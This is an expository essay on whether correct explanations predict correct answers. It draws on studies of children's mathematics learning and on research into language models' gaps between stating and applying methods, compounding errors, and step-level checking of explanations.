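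Matthews and Rittle-Johnson found no such gap in transfer, perhaps because their method group had more examples, practice with feedback, and prompts to explain. Learning a method by rote therefore does not always produce narrow skill. But a child who has just learned a method and solves every familiar problem may be unable to use it on a problem that looks slightly different.

### Right answers from wrong rules

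A wrong rule can give right answers as long as the problems stay within a narrow range. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali asked children whether equations such as 7 + 2 = 2 + 7 made sense. Of those who correctly said yes, 62% also accepted 5 − 3 = 3 − 5. These children apparently believed that the order of the numbers never matters. That belief always gives the right answer for addition, so a teacher who set only addition problems would have no reason to suspect the mistake.

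An explanation can be wrong even when the answer and the working are sound. One child in Matthews and Rittle-Johnson's study, given a problem with an 8 on each side and 7 + 3 left over, explained that "8 divided by 8 is 0 and 7 plus 3 is 10". The answer of 10 is correct. Eight divided by eight is 1, but the child had evidently seen that the eights cancel and used the wrong word. An overseer who marked the explanation strictly would have rejected a right answer from a child who more or less understood the problem.

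The sugar factory task provides an example in adults. Five of Buchner and colleagues' 38 students wrote that the way to get 9,000 tons was to keep the workforce at about 900. This rule matches a 9 with a 9 but ignores the factory's previous output, which the program uses in every calculation. The researchers simulated 5,000 managers who always employed 900 workers, and these managers hit the target on an average of 10.3 turns out of 30. The real students hit it on about 8 turns in their first block and 9 in their second.

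In cases like these, an explanation is worth reading even when the answer is right, because it can show the rule behind the answer. When a child says that order never matters, the teacher learns which problems to set next, which the child's right answers on familiar problems would not show. If only right answers counted, the wrong rule about the factory would score higher than the average person's real attempts to understand it.

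### The average link between understanding and skill

Rittle-Johnson and colleagues reviewed studies across mathematics that followed pupils over time, along with experiments that taught one kind of knowledge and measured both, and found that gains in conceptual knowledge led to gains in procedural knowledge and vice versa. But practice did not always build understanding. In a 2009 experiment by Canobi, children solved arithmetic problems for ten minutes on nine occasions. When the order of the problems brought out a principle, the children improved in both skill and understanding. The same problems in random order produced modest gains in skill and none in understanding.

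In the doctoral thesis *Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, Dlugosch (2023) pooled 34 studies with 7,253 learners in a meta-analysis. It estimated how well conceptual and procedural knowledge each predict the other later, among learners who started level on the kind being predicted. The path coefficient from conceptual to later procedural knowledge was 0.270 (95% confidence interval 0.221 to 0.318). So if two pupils begin with the same procedural score, and one is a standard deviation ahead on concepts, that pupil should end up about a quarter of a standard deviation ahead on procedures. The coefficient from procedural to later conceptual knowledge was 0.220 (0.172 to 0.268).

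These paths describe how learning develops over time, but an overseer who wants to infer skill from understanding at a single moment needs the correlation between the two at that moment. Dlugosch describes it as medium-sized, which by the usual convention means about 0.3. If both scores follow bell curves, a pupil in the better half on concepts would then have about a 60% chance of being in the better half on procedures, compared with 50% by guessing. A correlation of 0.5 would raise this only to 67%. Dlugosch adds that the true correlation may be slightly weaker than measured, because solving routine problems draws on both kinds of knowledge and the tests cannot fully separate them.

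Correlations vary widely around the average. *Relations Among Conceptual Knowledge, Procedural Knowledge, and Procedural Flexibility in Two Samples*, by Schneider, Rittle-Johnson and Star, reports on pupils who took tests before and after three days of lessons on solving equations, in which they explained worked examples with a partner. Dlugosch lists the correlations between conceptual and procedural scores for each sample. Among 228 pupils, the correlation was 0.19 before the lessons and 0.72 afterwards. On the same bell-curve assumption, the 60% figure would be 56% before the lessons and 75% after. Among another 304 pupils, the correlation was already 0.69 at the start. Several other algebra studies in the meta-analysis show a similar rise, though a small study of decimals shows none.

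This fits the idea that the ability to state a method and the ability to carry it out become linked once people have grasped the general rule. Luck may also explain the pattern, because pupils who know almost nothing get low scores that depend largely on chance, which weakens the correlation. Either way, a good grasp of the concepts predicts skill better in pupils who have studied the topic than in those who are just starting.

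Most of this evidence is about understanding rather than explaining. Between 25 and 32 of the samples in Dlugosch's analysis measured conceptual knowledge through tasks that need no explanation, such as comparing quantities or rating someone else's method. Only seven relied on explanations or definitions. Dlugosch found no reliable difference in results between tasks that asked pupils to explain their judgments and other measures.

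That finding is tentative because, as Dlugosch notes, the statistical model for the explanation tasks did not converge properly. The comparisons were also imprecise. One had a confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.175, so the difference could be more than half the size of the average path. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't establish whether a pupil's explanation predicts skill as well as a wordless test of the same concept does.

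All the correlations compare one person with another. A teacher who knows that a pupil explains things well has reason to expect more right answers from her than from her classmates. But if the pupil hands in ten answers, each with a good explanation, and one is wrong, the correlation doesn't help the teacher find it.

### What weakens the link in people

Long practice weakens the link between explanation and performance mostly when the explanation is poor. Experts and habitual users may explain a method badly but carry it out well, so a practised person's poor explanation should count for little against their work. Practice can also teach pupils to use a procedure without understanding it. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali cite a study by Hiebert and Wearne in which a significant number of children who used a correct procedure had still not learned the concepts behind it after three years.

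When a lesson supplies the wording of an explanation, more of the pupils who will fail to carry out the method can still explain it well. The likelihood ratio of a good explanation then falls towards 1, so it is weaker evidence that a pupil will succeed. Teachers get round this by asking pupils to explain the method in their own words or with a new example. This works because few pupils have heard a method explained in many different ways without learning to use it, but the same cannot safely be assumed of a language model.

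People who know a general rule and people who rely on a routine or remembered examples may do equally well on problems they have practised, but they differ on unfamiliar ones. An explanation helps to tell them apart if it gives a reason that would still apply when the format changes. A list of steps for the familiar format doesn't show what the person will do when those steps no longer fit.

Arithmetic slips are more likely in a long procedure than in a short one, and the studies of the equal sign largely leave them out. Both sets of researchers scored only whether a child chose a correct procedure. In Matthews and Rittle-Johnson's tests, children combined a correct procedure with an arithmetic error on just 3% of problems, so ignoring slips hardly mattered. But if each stretch of work as long as one of those problems carries an independent 3% risk of a slip, a calculation ten times as long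 will go wrong 26% of the time, even if the person doing it understands the method perfectly and can explain it without a flaw.

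## Models that state a method correctly and get the answer wrong

Language models, like people, are more likely to slip in a long calculation than in a short one. But they also make mistakes that are surprising after a good explanation. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, described how to compare decimals and then put 9.11 above 9.9. To test whether models that know a method carry it out correctly, researchers have asked them to use concepts they can define, and have given them a complete procedure to see how far they get with it.

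### Why a definition counts as evidence of understanding

Anyone who understands what a haiku is can tell whether any poem is one, and can write new ones on any subject. An examiner can't check all of that, so she asks for a definition, hears "three lines of five, seven and five syllables", and assumes the person can do the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption works for people and when it would fail for a model.

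They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each text in X, the set of relevant texts, as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set of interpretations that people hold, F_h, is small because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. For example, a person who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way.

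A keystone set is a smallest set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation of a concept get entirely right. A definition can serve as a keystone if everyone who misunderstands the concept also gets the definition wrong.

The guarantee covers only the interpretations in F_h. Models have their own set, F_l, which might include an interpretation that gets the definition right and the examples wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding". They conclude that keystones are valid tests of models if F_l and F_h are the same, though it is enough that models have no misunderstandings that people lack.

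In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in the scheme, it failed to produce the rhymes, and when asked about its own text, it answered that the words did not rhyme. GPT-4o could therefore both state the rule and recognise a breach of it. The problem seems to be more that it failed to apply the right idea of rhyme while writing than that it had the wrong idea.

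### Thirty-two concepts

To find out how common such cases are, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Of the 224 definitions, 211 (94.2%) were correct.

The researchers then tested how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly. In classification tasks, the model had to decide whether an example fitted the concept. In generation tasks, it had to produce a new example that met extra conditions, and in editing tasks, it had to change an example so that it fitted the concept or no longer did. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

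The researchers doubled the error rate for classification, but not the other two rates. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, and doubling makes that score 1. A classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of answers were wrong. The table gives the plain percentage of wrong answers in each domain, averaged over the seven models.

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
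|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The same model's failure rate could vary widely between domains. For concepts it had defined correctly, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory but only 18% of those on psychological biases.

A correct definition was therefore very weak evidence that a model would use the concept correctly. Each definition had one generation task, and models succeeded on about 127 of the 211 tasks where the definition was correct. Even if they failed all 13 tasks where the definition was wrong, learning that a definition was correct would raise the chance of success only from 57% to 60%.

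In a simulation, Mancoridis and colleagues credited a model with a concept only if it gave correct classifications as well as a correct definition. This longer test led to only modest gains on ten further questions.

Another test measured whether models were consistent. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept and later, in a separate query, classified them. GPT-4o was inconsistent 32% of the time, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini, both of which are trained to reason before answering. But consistency did not guarantee correctness, since DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

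### Would people do any better?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. They argue from selected examples that nobody who understood the concepts would make the models' mistakes. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. The studies of the equal sign support this objection. Nearly every child who could solve neither problem could still say what "equal" means, so a correct definition is imperfect evidence of understanding in people too.

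An overseer needs to know how often a model misapplies a concept it has defined correctly. The experiment measured this directly, though only for these tasks. Without a human comparison, it can't show how far the failures are peculiar to models, but an overseer doesn't need to know that.

Some of the tasks required much more than understanding the concept. A literary prompt could ask for an example about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". One game theory prompt asked for a game with an equilibrium in which a player chooses the first action with a specified probability, which takes calculation as well as understanding. The 71% failure rate in game theory may largely reflect the difficulty of meeting several numerical conditions at once. Such failures would still matter to an overseer, but they would be errors of execution rather than evidence that the model has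 a strange concept of equilibrium.

The classification scores for psychological biases are also questionable, because the correct answers depend on judgement. The examples were 40 posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting", and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of three hired experts. People can reasonably disagree about whether a post shows "naive cynicism", so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. DeepSeek-R1 got 41% of these questions wrong but only 9% of the game theory questions, which have definite answers.

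The experiment is also small, with only one generation task per concept, so each model's generation score has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Developers have since replaced all seven models, and only one of them, DeepSeek-R1, was trained to reason at length before answering.

### The gap in later tests

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on models released in 2026. Related studies from that year still find a gap between stating a method and applying it, but the size of the gap varies greatly with the task.

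*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what a character knows or believes with how well they use that information. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified mental states correctly 99.4% of the time, but predicted or judged the character's behaviour correctly only 27.5% of the time. The gaps on that benchmark ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. On a second benchmark they never exceeded nine points, and on a third, a Qwen model was seven points better at applying the information than at stating it. Changing how the models approached the questions recovered part of the lost accuracy, so in at least some of the failures, the models had the knowledge but didn't use it.

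Average scores can hide cases in which a model describes a correct method but doesn't carry it out. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on strategies for firms that compete over location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but carried one out in only one of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, 25.9% of the time. The study describes this gap as closed, but it also lists a gap of 14.8% for the same condition. Both figures make sense if the 14.8% counts cases in which a correct description went with a wrong action. On that reading, GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy in seven of 27 cases, and an overseer who trusted its action in those seven would have been wrong four times. Its other four correct actions came with wrong descriptions. Twenty-seven cases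 are too few for a reliable rate, but any study of explanations has to match each explanation with its answer.

Such gaps may arise partly because definitions are common in text and applications are not. Thousands of documents explain what a haiku is, but none say whether a poem written yesterday is one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, though the method was the same. Reasoning models do much better at such tasks, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

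Models can also misjudge definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context but sometimes rejected correct definitions.

### How small errors add up

The same explanation of how to add a column of numbers works whether the column has three entries or 1,000, but each additional entry is another chance to make a mistake when adding them.

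If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that it gets t steps right in a row is pᵗ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a model completes three steps without error 99.7% of the time and 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model can complete with a given success rate s:

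H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above, so the model can handle tasks about ten times as long. A short test would barely distinguish the three models, and their explanations of the method might be identical.

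The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a popular test because the number of moves it requires grows so fast. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short procedure solves the puzzle for any number of discs, but the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven discs, 36% with ten and 2% with 12.

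Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy often dropped abruptly once puzzles passed a certain size. They hypothesised that genuine algorithmic reasoning would degrade gradually, and took the abrupt drops as a sign of brittle heuristics. But they also give the formula p^(2ⁿ − 1) for solving the Tower of Hanoi, where p is the chance of getting each move right and n is the number of disks. This formula predicts an abrupt drop even for a model that follows the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate. An abrupt drop alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a model is relying on brittle heuristics or following the right algorithm with occasional errors.

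### Giving the model the method

A better way to separate knowing a method from carrying it out is to supply the method, so that the model only has to follow it. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The first step was easy for all but the smallest models. Yet when models answered without reasoning first, even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

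The models also became less accurate over successive turns, which the simple formula does not account for. The researchers edited the record of earlier turns to control how many mistakes it contained. By turn 100, models were much more accurate after a clean record than after one full of errors. Larger models were less affected by the length of the record but no less affected by the errors in it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by the errors, even when every answer in the record was wrong.

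Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's score would mean roughly one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and the task is easier than most long work because the numbers can be added in any order.

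*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on arithmetic procedures whose steps must be followed in order. Each procedure started with two numbers and listed between five and 95 steps, such as adding the last two results or dividing one earlier result by another. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest. It was about 24 percentage points lower when steps could use results from up to seven steps back than when they used only the most recent results.

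Compounding arithmetic errors can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Accuracy was 63% over five steps and 20% over 95, but a constant error rate matching the five-step result would have reduced it to about 0.02%. The averages combine strong and weak models, and easy and very hard procedures. Repeated multiplication produced some results with more than 190 digits, and accuracy was 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Many outputs also failed for reasons other than a wrong result. The share of outputs with a readable final answer fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures, and models increasingly wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained.

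Panda and colleagues tested no leading commercial models and allowed no tools, so their percentages are weak evidence of how well the best current systems perform. Their results still show that a model can have the right procedure and fail to follow it to the end. *LEAD* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from long puzzles in which the plan was trivial or supplied, and argues that models need to break such tasks into smaller parts to stay reliable.

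### Is the cause architectural?

Zhang argues that the gap comes from how language models are built and trained, and would persist in larger models of the same kind. He gives three reasons. A model represents a symbol such as "9.11" by blending the contexts in which it has appeared, including both decimals and software versions, so the symbol has no stable mathematical meaning. The layers that produce new values can only approximate exact operations. And training a model to predict the next word gives it no mechanism for using a description of a procedure to carry out that procedure.

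The last part fits the potemkin results well, but it doesn't follow that reliable execution is impossible. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four additions when it answered directly. Training a version of the same model, DeepSeek-R1, to write out its reasoning before answering raised this to more than 100.

Zhang's claim covers only models that work without tools or reasoning aids. He regards written steps as a way around the architecture's limits, not a fix for them, but either way they can make the answer right. Excluding such aids makes his claim harder to refute but less relevant to overseers, who mostly judge systems that have them.

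Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, make a newer architectural argument that does apply to models that reason in writing. They asked 12 models to put a list into a target order by swapping neighbouring items. Accuracy fell below 50% once the shortest solution needed somewhere between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. They propose that a model's hold on the current state of the list weakens as its reasoning gets longer, so that each step is riskier than the one before. Their fit for GPT-4o is

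error rate at step d = 0.02 + 0.001 × d

If GPT-4o's error rate stayed at 2%, it would have a 50% chance of getting through about 34 steps. Because the rate rises, the number drops to about 22. For a 95% chance, the limit is only two steps.

Their main evidence that training can't remove the limit is that training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the ideal length gained less than one percentage point. But they trained only this one small model. The models also had to find the right swaps, so the test mixed planning with execution. And o3-mini got further than the other 11 models, including the larger o3, which Guo and colleagues attribute to o3-mini's reasoning strategies. GPT-5's 2,176 additions also suggest that this type of model has no single limit of 20 or 30 steps. How far a model gets depends on the task and on how it was trained.

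More recent models still lose accuracy as tasks of this general kind get harder. On *PetriBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about systems whose state keeps changing, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.5% on easy problems to 69% on hard ones, and Claude Opus 5 from 94% to 54.5%, both at their highest reasoning setting. Weaker models scored close to 50% at every difficulty level, which suggests guessing gets about half the answers right.

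Tools matter more than any of these differences between models. If a model writes its method as a program and a computer runs it, the computer carries out exactly what the program states, so a correct statement of the method leads to a correct result and the number of steps hardly matters. Zhang cites a commentary in which models did better at the Tower of Hanoi by writing a short program than by listing the moves. When Guo and colleagues gave their models an exact solver, accuracy on puzzles needing more than 20 swaps rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. The remaining failures came from mistakes in formatting the problem for the solver or copying out its solution.

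Long computer-checked proofs are stronger evidence against a fixed limit on exact work. AI systems now write proofs many thousands of lines long in languages such as Lean, in which a program checks every step. If each line had an independent 0.1% chance of containing an uncorrectable error, a 10,000-line proof would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. The checker removes that risk by rejecting faulty steps so that the model can try again. A model's success with a checker is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on an equally long task without one, even if it explains the method just as well in both.

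## Correct answers with wrong explanations, and what checking each step can establish

A model can state a method correctly and still get the answer wrong. It can also get the answer right with a poor explanation or none, as people do. People managing a simulated sugar factory often hit their targets but couldn't describe how, and pupils sometimes reach right answers from wrong rules. An overseer who rejects every badly explained answer will reject some correct ones. How many correct answers she rejects depends on whether the model can put its method into words and whether it used the steps it wrote down to reach its answer.

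### Rules that models follow but cannot state

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested whether models could state simple rules that they followed. In each task, a hidden rule such as "starts with the word 'lizard'" sorted strings of five words into true and false. The researchers trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, until it sorted more than 90% of strings correctly for each of ten rules. The strings included misleading ones, such as one that contained "parisian" when the rule required "paris". When the researchers then prompted the model to state the rules, all 200 of its explanations were wrong. Even after further training on correct explanations, it never produced a correct explanation for seven of the ten rules.

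GPT-3 may have learned something slightly different from the intended rules. When the researchers left one kind of misleading string out of its training, it sorted more than 90% of those strings correctly for only three rules. But they accepted any statement that matched the model's behaviour, and GPT-3 also struggled when it only had to choose between the right rule and a wrong one. GPT-4 did much better. Working from labelled examples in its prompt, it stated 72% of rules correctly, compared with 7% for GPT-3 in the same test. (Each model faced the three rules that it sorted best.)

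The trained GPT-3's explanations were wrong every time, so an overseer could not have used them to tell which strings the model had sorted correctly.

Models can also give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, yet fail to pick it out when asked. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, used 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one inflection, as with "many details remain" and "many details remains". They compared how often a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability with how often it picked that sentence when asked directly, and they call the difference the "inarticulate gap".

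Llama 3 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability 79% of the time but picked it only 57% of the time when asked, where guessing gives 50%. The gap was smaller in the other models and reversed in Gemma 4, which scored 76% on probabilities and 82% on questions. Before instruction training, Gemma 4 had scored 86% and 84%, so the reversal came from a larger drop in its probability score. The test is easier than stating a rule of grammar, so it may understate how much models cannot put into words. However, some wrong replies may reflect trouble with the question format, and the models answered without written reasoning.

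Some concepts may be hard to convey even for strong models. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured how much of 1,270 concepts one model can pass on to another. The concepts come from fields such as humour, peer review and patents, and include whether a joke ends with a surprise. A sender model labels texts yes or no, following a prompt that describes the concept. A receiver model sees the labelled texts but not the prompt, and writes down the rule that it infers. The researchers then apply the prompt and the inferred rule to new texts, which gives two sets of labels, m and m′. They calculate the mutual information between them:

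I(m; m′) = H(m) − H(m | m′)

H(m) is the uncertainty about the original labels, and H(m | m′) is the uncertainty that remains given the new labels. The result is zero if the inferred rule captures nothing of the concept.

Spangher and colleagues repeated this with 14 models of varying ability. Their standard was simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. The models already reached that standard on 321 concepts. On 884, scores were still rising with the strongest models, and on 65 they levelled off below the standard. Many of the 65, such as a comedian's voice, depend on who wrote a text and for whom. GPT-5.6, which is far stronger than the 14 models, fell short on all 65. People seem to do better, since earlier studies found moderate to high human agreement on 76% of these concepts.

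The method measures communication, so a consistently wrong rule can score well. A low score is also ambiguous because a model may lack the concept altogether, as Spangher and colleagues suspect of the 65. An overseer who asks a model about comic voice should therefore expect a vague explanation whether its judgement is right or wrong, so the vagueness is little reason to reject the judgement.

### When a false claim points to a wrong answer

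Many explanations make specific claims that an overseer can check. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) asked what such checks show about the answer. They called an explanation factual if its claims match the passage given with the question, and consistent if it leads to the model's answer. In one invented passage, Danielle is a student, Thomas is a plumber, Mary hangs out with Danielle, and James hangs out with Thomas. The question is who hangs out with a student, and the answer is Mary.

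Ye and Durrett report how often factuality and correctness coincided. The figures below are calculated from their percentages for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, with 250 questions in each row. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs.

| Questions | Order | Right answers with a factual explanation | Wrong answers with a factual explanation | Likelihood ratio |
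|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented passages | Answer first | 88% | 8% | 11 |
| Invented passages | Explanation first | 84% | 58% | 1.5 |
| HotpotQA | Answer first | 93% | 41% | 2.3 |
| HotpotQA | Explanation first | 98% | 49% | 2.0 |

On the invented passages, a factual explanation was strong evidence of a right answer when the model answered first and weak evidence when it explained first. Part of the reason is that no true account of the passage leads to a wrong answer, so an explanation that does lead to one must contain a false claim. When the model answered first, 95% of its explanations led to its answer, and nearly every wrong answer came with a false claim. When it explained first, only 65% did. In many cases it wrote two true sentences and then gave an answer that did not follow from them.

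A false claim in an explanation could be a better guide to whether the answer was right than a true one. On HotpotQA, when the model explained before answering, only 3 of the 51 answers with a non-factual explanation were right. A model can make any answer follow from its explanation by inventing facts, and on its own, consistency between explanation and answer was a poorer guide than factuality in most settings. When the model answered first on the invented passages, 98% of its right answers and 92% of its wrong ones had explanations that led to them.

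Ye and Durrett also used the check to improve the model's answers. They went through its five most likely answers to each question about the invented passages and took the first with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The passages and explanations had a fixed format, so a program could check the explanations by matching sentences. This is rarely possible with ordinary explanations.

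Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, studied explanations that consist of quotations. Models answered questions about documents and quoted the parts that supported their answers. The researchers compared these quotations with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. Precision is the share of the quoted text that annotators had marked, recall is the share of the marked text that the model quoted, and F1 combines the two in a score from 0 to 1. GPT-4's average F1 scores were:

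| Dataset | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks in online comments) | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Evidence Inference (effects of medical treatments) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The difference on HealthFC could be due to chance. On SciFact and WikiAttack it is very large and nearly all in precision. GPT-4's recall on SciFact was 0.77 for right answers and 0.75 for wrong ones, while its precision fell from 0.84 to 0.12. The scoring may explain part of the difference. In WikiAttack, annotators marked evidence only in comments that were attacks, so if GPT-4 called a harmless comment an attack, anything it quoted was scored as incorrect.

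An overseer has no expert-marked passages to compare a model's quotations with, and a quotation that differs from an expert's choice may still be good evidence. When GPT-4 missed most of the marked evidence in HealthFC, it could usually still answer correctly after the researchers deleted that evidence from the document, evidently because other parts of the document supported the same answer.

*Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) reports that verifiability does not correlate with accuracy, but it uses "verifiability" in a different sense. It measures how often other models reach the same answer as the original model after reading its reasoning, whether or not that answer is right. The paper ranks four models by this score and by accuracy on five sets of questions. The two rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.20,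 where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Four models are too few to rule out a relationship. The comparison is also between models, so it does not show whether one model's answers are more likely to be right when other models reach the same answer from its reasoning.

### When valid steps guarantee the answer

The invented passages illustrate a general rule. An explanation guarantees its answer if it meets three conditions:

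1. Its starting claims are true.
2. Each step follows from those claims and the steps before it.
3. The answer follows from the steps.

A wrong answer cannot have an explanation that meets all three conditions, so P(E | wrong) is zero. If the overseer is right that an explanation meets them, the answer is certain to be correct, however poor the model's record. A computer-checked proof is the clearest example, because people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

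The guarantee works in one direction only. A broken step removes it but does not make the answer wrong. Suppose a model multiplies 25 by 16:

25 × 10 = 250

25 × 6 = 140

250 + 140 = 400

The answer is right, but 25 × 6 is 150, not 140, and 250 + 140 is 390, not 400. The first mistake makes the total 10 too low, and the second adds the 10 back. An overseer who checks the steps will find both errors and may reject a correct answer, while one who checks only the answer won't learn that the model's arithmetic is unreliable.

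Two unrelated errors rarely cancel out. A right answer after a wrong step is more likely if the model reached it some other way, for example by having seen the problem before. It is also more likely when there are few possible answers. A model that reasons badly and then guesses will get about half of yes-or-no questions right and about a quarter of four-option questions, but almost no open-ended calculations. A wrong step is therefore much stronger evidence against a calculated number than against a yes-or-no answer.

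Other kinds of explanation can change the odds that an answer is right, but they don't guarantee it, even if everything in them is true. A statement of method is equally true whether the model then gets the answer right or wrong. A summary leaves out steps, and the faulty step may be among them. A list of considerations can be accurate without settling the question. For example, fever, a cough and a raised white-cell count all support a diagnosis of pneumonia, but patients with other infections have them too.

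### Grading each step

Researchers first applied this idea on a large scale in mathematics. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared two ways of training a reward model to grade solutions. Outcome supervision trains it on whether the final answer is right. Process supervision trains it on labels for the individual steps. For the second method, people marked steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the researchers used the labels up to the first incorrect step. The full set had 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. The resulting reward model estimates the probability p that each step is correct, and multiplies these to score a solution with n steps:

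score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Lightman and colleagues then used each reward model to select the best of many solutions to each problem. The solutions selected with process supervision had the right answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9% with process supervision and 63.8% with outcome supervision.

One likely reason is that outcome supervision counts a right answer with wrong reasoning as a good example. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues replaced the automatic check of final answers with verdicts from their large process-supervised model, which could mark such solutions down. Reward models trained on these verdicts did better than those trained on final answers, but worse than those trained on step labels.

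These comparisons checked only whether the final answers were correct. They show that grading steps helps to pick out a right answer from several attempts at the same problem, but not that the steps in the chosen solutions were sound.

Step labels may not be essential either. Lightman and colleagues note that an earlier comparison on primary-school mathematics found little difference between the two methods. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. If those assumptions hold, the advantage of step labels may come from current training algorithms.

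Any real checker of steps makes mistakes, and its false alarms matter more in long explanations. Suppose a checker misses 20% of broken steps and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones, and that half of the answers are right and have only sound steps, while each wrong answer has exactly one broken step. If the checker flags something in a five-step explanation, the answer has a 6% chance of being right. In a 50-step explanation the chance is 31%, because a false alarm is much more likely. If the checker flags nothing, that is equally strong evidence that the answer is right at both lengths, with a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.20, or about 5.

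### Finding flaws behind a right answer

A grader who recognises that an answer is wrong knows there must be a flaw in the explanation. When the answer is right but the explanation is flawed, the grader has to find the flaw without that hint. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder this is. Its datasets contain long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Graders decide whether each answer is flawed and, if so, identify the flaw.

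In one test, each argument reaches the right verdict about whether a program works, but for a wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these arguments, compared with an expert baseline of 26%. In the main test of flawed arguments about programs, the figures were 77% and 60%.

The low expert score suggests that some of these cases are ambiguous. Recchia and colleagues compared each reply with a single expert's description, so a reply that identified a different but genuine flaw could be marked wrong. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Even so, when the researchers read the failures, they saw that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments for the right verdict, which fits the drop from 77% to 40%.

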